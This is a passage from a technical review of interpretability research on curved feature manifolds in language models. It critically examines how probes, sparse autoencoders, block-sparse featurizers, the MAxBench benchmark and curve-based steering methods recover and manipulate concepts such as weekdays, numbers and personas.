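Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, suggest a different way to make such claims precise. Researchers would specify which transformations of the activations they count as only a change of description. A claim is stronger if it holds under more transformations. For the weekday circle, this scheme gives the following results.

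| Claim | Survives any invertible linear map | Survives rotation and uniform scaling | Survives rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The days span a plane | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A linear probe can read the cosine and sine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The days lie on a circle, not a longer ellipse | No | Yes | Yes |
| The circle has a radius of 1 | No | No | Yes |

Supervised multi-dimensional scaling applies a linear map before it compares distances, so it can turn an ellipse into a circle. A good score therefore supports the claims in the first two rows but not the third. An unrestricted invertible map guarantees only that different activations stay different and can destroy all four properties, which helps explain why alignment is so easy under the theorem.

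Yao and colleagues also warn against using a probe's weights as a steering vector without further justification. If you double the scale of a coordinate, the steering vector's component along it has to double to have the same effect, while the probe's weight on it has to halve to give the same reading. On the ellipse (10 cos θ, sin θ), a probe for cos θ has a weight of 0.1 on the first coordinate, but moving from one end of the ellipse to the other along that coordinate takes a step of 20.

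Where a researcher reads the activations also matters. Inside an attention head, one can change the coordinates of the query and key vectors in ways that cancel out when the head compares them. This can change the angles measured there, but it leaves the residual stream and the model's output exactly the same.

### What a careful study should report

A study of a possibly curved feature should report the following:

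- **The targets.** A score of 0.66 for the day number means little without the score for the cosine and sine beside it. If the researchers tried other targets or shapes, their scores belong in the paper too, including near-ties.
- **The size of the problem.** Readers need the number of distinct values, not just the number of prompts, along with the number of coordinates the probe could use.
- **Performance on unseen values.** For weekdays, this means leaving out all prompts about Thursday and then predicting where Thursday lies.
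- **Controls.** The same probe should be fitted to shuffled labels and to an untrained copy of the network.
- **The exact claim.** "The cosine and sine are linearly readable at layer 8" is easier to defend than "the days form a circle", which also requires a choice of how to measure angles and distances.
- **An intervention at more than one layer.** In Cacioli's experiments, the layer with the clearest geometry had almost no specific effect on the answer, so the best probing layer may be the wrong place to test whether the network uses the feature.

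## Do sparse autoencoders find curved features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, so unlike a probe, it could in principle find curved features that no researcher had thought to look for. But its dictionary contains only straight directions. In practice, an SAE usually preserves a curve but splits it among many directions that each cover a short stretch. Researchers call this *tiling*. Nothing in the dictionary indicates which directions belong to the same curve.

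### What the sparsity penalty rewards

An SAE converts an activation x into a strength zᵢ for each direction in its dictionary. The strengths cannot be negative, and most are zero. Training minimises

‖x − Σ zᵢDᵢ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ,

where each Dᵢ is a direction of length 1 and λ sets the price of using it. A common variant called TopK drops the penalty and lets only the K strongest directions fire.

The flat weekday circle, with radius 1, lies in a plane spanned by two perpendicular axes. Because strengths can't be negative, covering both axes takes four directions, and almost every point on the circle needs two of them at once. The table shows the effect of spacing more directions evenly around the circle. It gives the average sparsity penalty for rebuilding a point exactly from the two directions on either side of it, and the average error if only the nearest one is active.

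| Directions on the circle | Total strength, two firing | Squared error, one firing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 18% |
| 8 | 1.05 | 5% |
| 24 | 1.01 | 0.6% |

The total strength can't fall below 1, the length of the point, so going from 4 directions to 24 achieves almost all of the possible reduction in the penalty. A TopK SAE also benefits, because one direction is now nearly enough to represent the point, leaving the other free for a different concept.

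In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small SAEs on a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added directions, levelling off only after dozens. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues more generally that the standard objective favours using more directions than are needed to span a multi-dimensional feature's subspace.

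### When would an SAE capture a whole curve?

Bhalla and colleagues define the compact alternative as *subspace capture*. An SAE captures a manifold at precision ε if there is a fixed set S of at most k directions such that

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)Dᵢ‖ ≤ ε, summing over i in S, for every point x on the manifold.

Here k is the manifold's embedding dimension. The same few directions serve every point, and their strengths change smoothly along the curve.

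Their recovery theorem guarantees capture under three conditions:

- The manifold lies in a flat k-dimensional subspace, and some k directions in the dictionary span it.
- The dictionary is *incoherent*, meaning that the dot product of any two different directions is at most μ in absolute value, with μ < 1/(2k − 1).
- The SAE rebuilds every point on the manifold with an error of at most δ.

The precision is then proportional to δ. The second condition prevents other directions in the dictionary from being mistaken for the correct k directions. It gets stricter as k grows: the limit is 1/3 for a plane and 1/11 for a curve that spans six dimensions, like the one for character counts. A circle tiled with 24 directions far exceeds the limit, because neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.97.

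The theorem assumes an idealised encoder that chooses directions one at a time, but a trained SAE computes all the strengths in one pass and may miss the right group.

Because strengths must also be non-negative, two directions can reach only the wedge between them, so a circle around the origin needs at least three. But any three directions in a plane include two whose dot product is at least 0.5 in absolute value, which exceeds the limit of 1/3. An ordinary SAE with a small error can therefore meet the conditions only for a curve that lies to one side of the origin.

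### Shattering, capture and dilution

Tiling takes two forms. In *shattering*, each direction fires on its own patch of the manifold and rarely alongside another. For example, an SAE might have one direction for each day of the week. In *dilution*, several directions fire at every point, in overlapping groups. Monday might activate one direction for Monday, another for the start of the week and a third for working days, and no small group of directions would account for the whole circle of days.

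To see when each outcome occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations in 128 dimensions. They used 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, Möbius strips and helices, and added four of them together in each activation. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 directions, letting 3 to 25 fire at once. For each shape, they kept about as many directions as its embedding dimension and measured how well those directions reconstructed it.

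The SAE captured the shapes best with a budget near K = 4. With a smaller budget, it split them across unrelated groups of directions, and with a larger one, it diluted them.

The location of the peak is odd because the shapes have embedding dimensions of 1 to 4, so fully capturing four shapes takes about ten active directions on average. Even the best SAE can't have captured everything. When the researchers instead grouped directions by their firing patterns, the groups were cleanest at K = 8 to 16, which fits that count better.

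Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 directions each. They tested how well the SAEs reconstructed concepts such as weekdays, years, ages, temperatures and colours, adding directions in order of how much each explained. Reconstruction quality levelled off only when the number of directions was well beyond the manifolds' embedding dimension, so they concluded that current SAEs dilute manifolds. However, the curve they report is an average over concepts and SAEs, and SAEs may reconstruct some concepts better than others.

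The pieces sometimes follow a meaningful pattern. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some directions that responded to the last digit and others that carried information about the decade. This resembles the base-10 circles that Llama uses for arithmetic. The SAE's design also affects how it divides the space. Around the weekday representations, TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, while SAEs with a penalty on total activation strength divided it along straight lines.

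### Finding the pieces that belong together

Researchers could try to reassemble a manifold that an SAE has split. Engels and colleagues did this by clustering directions with high cosine similarity, but this can miss a manifold whose directions are not similar. Monday and Thursday point in nearly opposite directions on the flat weekday circle, and no two days point in similar directions on the six-dimensional loop. Even if an SAE captures a manifold perfectly, the directions that span it may be perpendicular.

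Bhalla and colleagues therefore group directions by when they fire. They set sᵢ to +1 if direction i fires on an input and −1 if it doesn't, then fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ), with the first sum running over pairs.

The term hᵢ accounts for how often direction i fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if directions i and j tend to fire together and negative if they exclude each other. It is zero if they are independent once the state of every other direction is known, so two directions that fire together only because each fires with a third have zero coupling.

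Capture produces positive couplings within a group, shattering produces negative ones, and dilution produces a mixture. The method therefore clusters directions by the size of their couplings, regardless of sign. It then keeps the clusters whose strengths vary mainly along a few dimensions.

In Llama, this recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found one the researchers hadn't looked for, which tracks how uncertain a measurement is in scientific text.

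The evidence that the Ising model is needed is weak. The comparison with four simpler measures used only nine directions, the top three for each of three concepts. The Ising couplings separated the concepts clearly and cosine similarity did not, but a simpler measure, the probability that one direction fires given that another does, worked about as well as the couplings.

Exclusion is also hard to detect between rare directions. If two directions each fire on one token in 10,000, they would fire together by chance about once in 100 million tokens, so telling whether they fire together less often than chance would take several hundred million tokens. This is less of a problem for diluted manifolds, since some of their pieces fire together.

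Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) report in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* that they tried Ising-style couplings and other groupings on SAEs for image models "without great success". Bhalla and colleagues themselves call this kind of regrouping a workaround.

### Does a larger dictionary buy features or tiles?

A dictionary with a million directions might contain a million features, or far fewer, with thousands of directions spread over each common manifold. Michaud and colleagues worked out when each would happen. They assume that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that giving a feature n directions reduces its loss to n^−β. The SAE divides its N directions among the features to minimise the total loss.

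If β is larger than α, extra directions on a manifold soon stop helping, and the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, tiling common manifolds pays better than finding rare features, and the number found grows only as

N^((1 + β)/(1 + α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary 1,000 times larger finds only 126 times as many features. A single manifold can be enough to limit how many features an SAE finds. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold with β much smaller than α, and an SAE with 100 million directions found only 3 million features.

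It is unclear whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody knows α or β. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 on artificial hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions. To estimate α, they measured how firing frequency declines from common to rare directions in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The slopes were −0.57 and −0.74, which they read as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But by their formula the slope should be −(1 + α), which would make α negative and put these SAEs in the harmless regime.

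Their best argument against the problem is that real features vary in strength. When they let the radius of their artificial spheres vary between 0.5 and 2, extra directions stopped improving the SAEs at about two per dimension. The weekday circles in language models also vary in radius.

A likely reason is that these SAEs activate a direction only when its dot product with the input exceeds a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a direction activates within 26 degrees of its centre on a circle of radius 1, within 63 degrees at radius 2, and never at radius 0.5, so it can't pick out a narrow wedge that includes points at every radius. TopK SAEs instead keep the directions with the largest dot products, so they could still tile such a feature, but Michaud and colleagues tested only threshold designs.

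They also checked for dense tiling directly. In Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few directions had a near-identical neighbour. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 directions with a neighbour at a similarity above 0.97, but in the one dictionary they examined, those neighbours never fired. InceptionV1 had many more close pairs, but these could be duplicates rather than tiling. This is some evidence against dense tiling of flat manifolds in Gemma, but it doesn't rule out tiling of strongly bent curves.

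### Do manifolds explain the known failures of SAEs?

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds explain three common complaints about SAEs: different training runs produce different dictionaries, steering with single directions is unreliable, and automatic labels are poor.

The argument about different dictionaries is the best supported. Rotating 24 evenly spaced directions by a few degrees covers a circle equally well, so there is no reason to expect two runs to learn the same directions. When Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs, the individual directions matched poorly, but the SAEs' responses to points on a given manifold matched well.

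*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) similarly found, across many runs, models and layers, that directions that didn't recur from one run to the next were still concentrated in low-dimensional subspaces that did recur.

But they also found that these unstable directions had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions, and responded mostly to rare surface patterns in the text. If tiling were the main cause of instability, directions for common concepts such as dates and numbers should also be unstable, and those presumably do affect the model's predictions. Manifolds may explain much of the instability, but not for the features that researchers most want to study.

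The steering argument is geometrically sound. Adding Monday's vector to Thursday's on the weekday circle gives a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, at less than half the normal radius. However, Bhalla and colleagues don't experimentally compare single directions with whole groups, so unreliable steering could have other causes.

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives two example labels from the temperature manifold, "Cold weather and its effects" and "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments". Each seems accurate for the part of the manifold it covers. Leaving out that the two directions belong to opposite ends of one scale is a milder failure than a wrong label.

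### Learning groups from the start

Regrouping wouldn't be necessary if the dictionary consisted of subspaces. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, propose *block-sparse featurizers*, which divide the dictionary into blocks of a few directions each and charge for whole blocks. They minimise

½‖x − zD‖² + λ × (number of active blocks).

They derive this objective from a simple model in which each concept is either absent or drawn uniformly from a ball in its own subspace. Solving it exactly is impractical, so they train three approximations. One penalizes the length of each block's code. This length is 1 everywhere on the weekday circle, so extra directions don't reduce the penalty. Codes can also be negative, so two directions are enough to cover a plane.

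On artificial mixtures of shapes, a single block explained 93 to 97% of the variance in its shape, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. In the image model DINOv3, blocks described activations more compactly than single directions did, and the concepts, which included some for lighting and shadows, typically had two to four dimensions. In InceptionV1, the method found a single continuous curve that all the curve detectors read from.

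Jerpelea and Ananthram then tested one of the three versions on their own artificial data, which had 64 straight and 64 curved features. A single SAE direction reconstructs a circle poorly, so they also grouped the SAE's directions after training, in two ways. The scores are the share of a feature's variance that the best-matching direction, group or block recovered, averaged across features.

| Method | Features occur independently | Features tend to co-occur |
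|---|---|---|
| Single SAE directions | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE directions grouped afterwards | 0.60 and 0.65 | 0.41 and 0.59 |
| Blocks of three | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Learning blocks works better than regrouping, especially when features co-occur. But the blocks still split some features, usually into two nearly perpendicular parts. Which features split varied between training runs, and every feature fitted in one block in at least one of ten runs. Features split even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. When eight blocks were allowed to fire on mixtures of four features, every feature split.

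Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the problem with a rule that stops blocks with overlapping subspaces from firing together, which raised the share of well-recovered features from 77% to 90%. They had no success with blocks of different sizes. This is a limitation because a block of three can absorb up to three unrelated straight features. In the real image models they tested, most features were still split among several blocks.

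*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses object categories to help learn the groups. Its groups responded to more consistent image content than those of three comparable methods. Someone has to supply the categories, however, so the method loses some of the appeal of an unsupervised search.

Less of this work has been done on language models. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, rotate the whole activation space and divide it into perpendicular subspaces, choosing the rotation that brings each activation as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within every subspace. The idea is that many inputs share nearly the same value of a single variable, such as the previous word, but fewer share nearly the same combination of two variables. Close neighbours should therefore be more common in a subspace that holds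 only one variable. The method merges subspaces that still carry much information about each other.

They tested this by patching one subspace at a time in circuits that researchers had already mapped in GPT-2 small. A score of 1 means one subspace carries the whole effect, and 0 means all subspaces carry it equally. The method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative and 0.21 for random subspaces.

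Its main limitation is that the subspaces must be exactly perpendicular. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so it can hold at most 384 such planes, whereas superposition would allow many more. Block-sparse featurizers don't have this limit, since their blocks can overlap.

### What MAxBench measures

To compare such methods on language models, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, test whether the recovered shape contains the whole concept and nothing else. The benchmark covers animals, countries, vehicles, plants, weekdays and years. For each concept, a method first produces a direction, a flat subspace or a curve. The researchers draw random points s from it and mix them into the model's activation h while it answers an unrelated prompt:

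h′ = (1 − α)h + αs.

Another language model then scores the answers from 0 to 2 on four criteria: whether they mention the concept, read fluently, follow the prompt and cover a variety of instances. The final score is the harmonic mean of the four, so one low score pulls it down sharply. For example, three 2s and a 0.5 give 1.14. If the concept is animals, a method that always produces "dog" therefore scores badly because its answers lack variety.

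| Method | All six concepts, Gemma 3 1B | Weekdays, Gemma 3 27B | Weekdays, Llama 3.1 8B | Weekdays, Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |
| One direction (difference of averages) | 1.04 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Selected SAE directions | 0.99 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| Flat subspace from PCA, with offset | 1.58 | 1.79 | 1.78 | 1.70 |
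| Curve through all seven day averages | – | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |

Flat subspaces did much better than single directions or SAE directions. Much of their advantage came from the offset, which centres the subspace on the concept's average activation instead of the origin. In Gemma 3 1B, random points scattered in every direction around that average scored 1.39 without any recovered subspace. This baseline did much worse in the other three models, so the choice of subspace also matters there.

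The curve scored highest only in Gemma 3 27B. It also had an advantage, because the researchers fitted it to all seven days but left some out for the other methods. When they left days out for the curve too, it scored 1.84, 1.69 and 1.64 in the three models, no better than the best flat subspace in any of them. In the larger models, asking for the concept generally worked best.

The low SAE scores are weak evidence about whether the dictionaries contain the weekday circle. Appapogu and colleagues gave the SAE subspaces no offset and drew their coefficients from a bell curve centered on zero, although SAE activations are never negative. With four directions, only one sample in 16 has no negative coefficients, so most of the test points are combinations that the SAE could never produce. A fairer test would sample coefficients from the directions' activations on text about weekdays.

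## Does steering along a curve work better than steering in a straight line?

In MAxBench, steering a model with points drawn from a curve worked no better than steering it with points from a flat subspace. But the benchmark doesn't test moving a model from one value to another. A curve should matter more for that task, because the straight line between two points on a curve leaves the curve.

On the unit weekday circle, Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre, far from any day's activation. The nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, are 0.81 away, almost the distance between neighbouring days (0.87). The midpoint of the shorter arc is on the circle, between Tuesday and Wednesday.

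How much this matters depends on how later layers use the point. Suppose a network takes the point's dot product with each day's vector, multiplies each result by 5, and converts the seven scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum. The table shows the network's outputs halfway from Monday to Thursday, on the flat circle and on the four-dimensional loop from earlier.

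| Halfway from Monday to Thursday | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Other days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat circle, along the curve | 2% | 48% | 48% | 2% | 0% |
| Flat circle, straight line | 14% | 29% | 29% | 14% | 14% |
| Bent loop, along the curve | 0% | 49% | 49% | 0% | 1% |
| Bent loop, straight line | 42% | 2% | 2% | 42% | 12% |

The straight path passes through the days in the right order on the flat circle, but it makes the answer less certain. On the bent loop, it skips Tuesday and Wednesday.

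### One curve for activations, another for outputs

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested steering along both curved and straight paths in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar questions about months, letters and ages. They averaged the last token's activation in layer 28 of 32 over all the questions with the same answer.

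Each curve is a cubic spline, a chain of short polynomial pieces that join smoothly. It was fitted through the averages of the activations after reducing them to 64 principal components. The curve is a closed loop for weekdays and months and is open for letters and ages.

They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. The probabilities add up to 1, so their square roots form a vector of length 1. The *Hellinger distance* between two lists p and q is

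d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2,

which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no overlap. If a model always gives the right day 80% and each neighbouring day 10%, its outputs for days one, two and three apart are at distances of 0.66, 0.95 and 1. The distance soon stops growing, so the output curve gets its order from the small probabilities on neighbouring days. Wurgaft and colleagues ran a spline through the average square-root vectors and measured distances along it.

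They then checked whether values that are far apart on the output curve are also far apart in the activations.

| Task | Correlation using distance along the activation curve | Correlation using straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The near-perfect results for letters and ages are less informative than they look, because the researchers supplied the order of the values. Distance along a curve is the sum of the steps between values, so any two curves that pass through the same values in the same order, with roughly even steps, will have highly correlated distances. An alphabet shuffled the same way in both spaces would probably score well too. For weekdays and months, the order came from the activations, because the researchers read the positions off the first two principal components.

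The choice of layer probably also helps, since layer 28 is close to the output, where one would expect activations to resemble the answers they lead to.

### Steering from Monday to Thursday

The correlations don't involve any intervention, so Wurgaft and colleagues next replaced the activation with points along each path:

- straight: π(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁
- curved: π(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

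Here h₀ and h₁ are the average activations for the starting and final values, u₀ and u₁ are their positions along the spline, and s maps a position to an activation. As t goes from 0 to 1, the first formula gives a straight path through activation space and the second gives a path along the curve. The researchers used 50 points per path and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts.

Steering along the curve moved the probability smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday, while steering along the straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours, as on the bent loop above. The researchers call this jumping "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens together had more probability than any single value of the concept.

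They measured how natural a path's outputs were with an *energy*, which adds up the distance from each output p to the nearest point q on the output curve:

E = Σ −ln(Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)), with the outer sum running over the 50 points.

Lower energy means the outputs look more like those the model gives without steering. Steering along the curve gave energies of 0.34 for weekdays, 0.36 for months, 2.42 for letters and 5.21 for ages. Steering in a straight line gave 0.93, 1.09, 6.95 and 13.49, which are 2.8 times as high on average.

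The ratio is similar across tasks, but steering in a straight line does more harm in some tasks than in others. The straight line's weekday total averages 0.019 per point over 50 points, which corresponds to a 98% overlap with a natural output. Most of the straight weekday path therefore does little harm, although the middle could be much worse than the average. For ages, the overlap is only 76% along the straight line, compared with 90% along the curve.

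The two methods also differed in how much of the activation they changed. Straight steering replaced all of it, while curved steering changed only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. Some of the difference in energy could come from this rather than from the shape of the path. A straight line within the same 64 components would have been a better control.

### From natural outputs back to the curve

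If natural outputs depend on staying near the activation curve, the outputs alone should be enough to recover that curve. Wurgaft and colleagues picked 20 points along the output curve between two values, then searched for activations that made the model produce those outputs. The search started from the straight line and could adjust 32 of the 64 components.

The resulting paths bent towards the activation curve. On a score where 1 means that a path lies exactly on the curve, they reached 0.77 for weekdays (compared with 0.42 for straight lines), 0.75 for months (0.32), 0.78 for letters (0.23) and 0.47 for ages (0.24).

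This is better evidence than the correlations because the search did not use the shape of the activation curve. But the score counts only the directions in which the curve extends, so it misses any drift in other directions. For every task except weekdays, the researchers also penalised activations whose length differed from that of the endpoints, to keep the search out of a "high-norm shortcut basin". That shortcut suggests that activations far from the curve can also produce natural outputs.

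### Three ways to measure a path

Wurgaft and colleagues describe these methods as the same procedure with different measures of distance. A *metric* G sets the cost of a small step at each point in activation space. The length of a path is

L = ∫ √(π′(t)ᵀ G(π(t)) π′(t)) dt,

and steering follows the shortest path between two activations. They define three metrics:

- **Flat:** G = I, where I is the identity matrix. A step costs the same everywhere and in every direction, so the shortest path is a straight line.
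- **Density:** G(h) = I / (αp(h) + β), where p(h) is proportional to how densely ordinary activations fill the space around h, and α and β are constants. Steps are cheap where activations are common, so the shortest path should follow the curve.
- **Pullback:** G(h) = JᵀgJ + εI. The matrix J gives the change in the output for each small change in the activation, and g measures the size of that change. A step costs as much as it alters the output, plus a small charge ε.

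If the weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the straight line from Monday to Thursday is 1.95 long and the arc is 2.69 long. Under a density metric, the arc becomes the shorter path once distance off the circle is weighted more than 1.38 times as heavily as distance along it.

Their main claim is that the density and pullback metrics give roughly the same paths. Their experiments support this only indirectly, because the experiments used the spline in place of a density estimate and searched for output-matching paths without calculating J.

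The spline may not be the shortest path under a density metric. The weekday activations form seven clusters, so the stretches of the curve between them may contain hardly any ordinary activations. Whether those stretches represent anything the network uses is a separate question. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) reports that steering along a similar spline in early layers changes the model's answer in steps.

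The pullback metric has a different weakness. The outputs cover only seven days and an "other" category, so they can vary in very few independent ways, while the activation has 4,096 coordinates. The metric is therefore only ε in nearly every direction, and many very different paths have almost the same length.

### Grids, cylinders and a car in a valley

The same method works on surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues used Park and colleagues' random-walk task, with unrelated words arranged on a 5-by-5 grid or a 9-by-9 cylinder. They gave the model walks of 2,048 words and fitted a smooth surface through the average activation for each word. Distances along this surface correlated at 0.99 with distances along the output surface for both shapes, while straight-line distances correlated at 0.90 for the grid and 0.81 for the cylinder.

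Moving along one coordinate of the grid surface shifted the model's predictions horizontally, with almost no vertical change, and moving along the other did the reverse. Steering in a straight line again made the predictions jump between distant nodes. Here too, the researchers supplied the true coordinates of every node.

They also found a two-dimensional structure for weekdays. For Llama 3.1 70B, questions became harder as the number of days to add rose from 1 to 20, and the weekday circles for easier and harder questions were stacked like slices of a bent cylinder. Steering around the circles for sums of up to 15 days kept the weekdays in order, and the answers were less certain on the circles for larger numbers.

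The last experiment used a small recurrent network trained to predict video frames of a car in a valley. The researchers fitted a curve through the average activations for 100 ranges of the car's position, then steered between two positions, either along the curve or in a straight line. The predicted frames showed the car moving smoothly uphill when they followed the curve, whereas the straight line produced a blurred or ambiguous car that then jumped to its destination.

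These frames are the experiment's only real evidence about the network's output. The "output" probabilities for each position came from a formula based on the distance between the activation and the average activations on the curve. Because the second of the two curves was calculated from the first, the reported correlation of 0.99 between them is close to guaranteed.

### Changing a belief without widening it

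Sarfati and colleagues compared straight and curved steering on their number task, in which Llama 3.2 1B infers a bell curve from a list of numbers. Mistakes are easier to interpret on this task. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations traced a curve. Varying the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500 produced a second curve, roughly perpendicular to the first. They found similar shapes in larger Llama models and in two other model families.

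Suppose the model has read numbers with a mean of 300 and a researcher wants it to predict a mean of 500. Straight steering adds half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300:

x′ = x + ½(x̄₇₀₀ − x̄₃₀₀).

Steering in a straight line and steering along a spline through the average activations both raised the mean of the predictions. The spline kept the standard deviation close to the intended 100, while the straight line made it much larger. A prediction can have the right mean but the wrong spread. For example, an even mixture of bell curves centered at 300 and 700, each with a standard deviation of 100, has a mean of 500 but a standard deviation of 224.

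The model can also produce wide predictions without steering. In another experiment, it read 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, after which the mean switched to 700. Its predictions soon centred on 700, but their spread widened first and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. So the model leaves the constant-spread curve when the evidence changes. Staying on the curve is the right choice for a researcher who wants to change only the mean, but it doesn't reproduce how the model updates its predictions.

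They also tried steering with the weights of their probes, which had a separate vector for each mean. Steering along a single direction, from the vector for 300 to the one for 700, again widened the spread of the predictions. Updating the direction along the way kept the spread steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

Changing the mean and the spread together is harder. Sarfati and colleagues tried to predict the activation for a new combination by adding the shift along one curve to the shift along the other. The predictions didn't match the real average activations, possibly because the two quantities interact. This kind of failure of additivity would break the "mixture of manifolds" formula. To steer two properties at once, a researcher may need labelled examples of their combinations as well as a separate curve for each property.

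### Tests by other groups

Both studies come from Goodfire, which promotes this approach, so outside comparisons are useful. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) made the closest one in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, using the same four tasks and the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model. They object that using the spline requires labeling every prompt and deciding in advance whether the values form a loop or a line.

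Their alternative trains a small network, called an encoder, to give two activations similar codes when they lead to similar outputs. Training requires a list of possible answers, such as the seven day names, but the answers don't have to be in order and individual prompts don't need labels. Steering then follows the shortest path as measured by the encoder, whose distances approximate the pullback metric.

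At the end of the path, this method gave the target answer 1.4 to 5.7 times as much probability as the better of the straight line and the spline. Its energy was 12 times lower for weekdays and 2.4 times lower for months, but higher for letters and ages. Oozeer and colleagues attribute part of their method's success to the fact that it replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation, while the other two changed only 64 components. In the Goodfire experiment, the straight line replaced the whole activation instead, so it is unclear which method that mismatch favoured.

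In a second outside test, *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) used longer answers and a less tidy concept, persona. They collected activations from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters while the models played about 2,000 personas, such as a pediatrician who avoids conflict. To steer from one persona to another, they found the shortest route through a network of similar personas and smoothed it into a curve. They then generated dialogues of at least 20 turns at ten points along each route.

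For the quarter of persona pairs with the highest ratio of curved distance to straight distance, the curved path gave more consistent replies than the straight path in Llama 3.1 8B (0.72 against 0.58) and smoother changes in personality (0.69 against 0.52). For the quarter with the lowest ratios, all the methods performed about equally well. Human raters gave the curved path a mean naturalness score of 3.82 out of 5 and the straight path 3.41.

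Xu and colleagues recommend the curved path when the ratio of its length to the straight-line distance is above 1.2, which is the case for about 60% of random pairs. On the flat weekday circle, the ratio is 1.03 for neighbouring days, 1.15 for days two apart and 1.38 for days three apart, so only the three-day moves would need the curve. Their ratio isn't a pure measure of bending, because steps in rarely used directions also count as longer. Their consistency score is also higher when replies resemble each other, so a repetitive persona could score well.

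When a concept lies on a straight line, the two methods are the same, and Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* accepts that ordinary steering works. Straight steering can also fail for reasons other than the concept's curvature. *Curveball Steering* (2026) examined activations from a dataset about whether a model accepts correction, and found that different clusters of activations needed substantially different steering directions. Adding a single vector everywhere is then a compromise, whether or not the intermediate values lie on a curve.

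*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the steering vector. The model's behaviour is extremely sensitive to a few directions that account for only 1 to 5% of a typical vector's squared length. Steering along those directions alone reversed the intended effect on 53 to 100% of inputs, depending on the condition. Removing them barely changed where the vector pointed (cosine similarity stayed above 0.974) but made the model's response bend much less sharply. If these directions are the main cause of failure, removing them from a straight vector might solve the problem without fitting a curve.

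### Who needs the values in between?

In the weekday experiment, both paths start at Monday's average and end at Thursday's, so the energy score mostly reflects the points in between. But someone who wants the model to answer "Thursday" can directly insert Thursday's average, which is already needed to fit the spline.

The path matters more when researchers have no data to average for the target. For example, they might have data for means of 300, 400 and 500 but want to steer to 450, or they might want a persona partway between two others. The path also matters when steering has to stop partway because nobody knows in advance how strong it should be. The belief and persona results are more relevant to these cases than the weekday result, but neither shows that curved steering helps with a practical task.

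For most of the behaviours that people want to steer, researchers don't yet have what they need to fit a spline. Wurgaft and colleagues chose concepts with known values in a known order, and the model gives the value in its next token. Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, has no agreed list of values, and it shows up over whole replies. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal, sycophancy and persuasion as future tests, and say these may need a different kind of description.

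Natural output may also be the wrong goal for steering. A steered model gets a better energy score when it behaves more as it would without steering, but developers often steer a model because they don't like its usual behavior. For example, a model steered to be more honest than it has ever been would score badly.

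## Do the points between known values mean anything to the network?

A researcher who fits a curve to the weekdays starts with seven average activations and interpolates between them. Anyone who steers to a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday therefore assumes that it stands for something, such as midnight or uncertainty about which of the two days is meant. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, published in October 2026, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested the assumption that points all along the fitted curve correspond to meaningful values of the concept, which they call the *continuous manifold assumption*.

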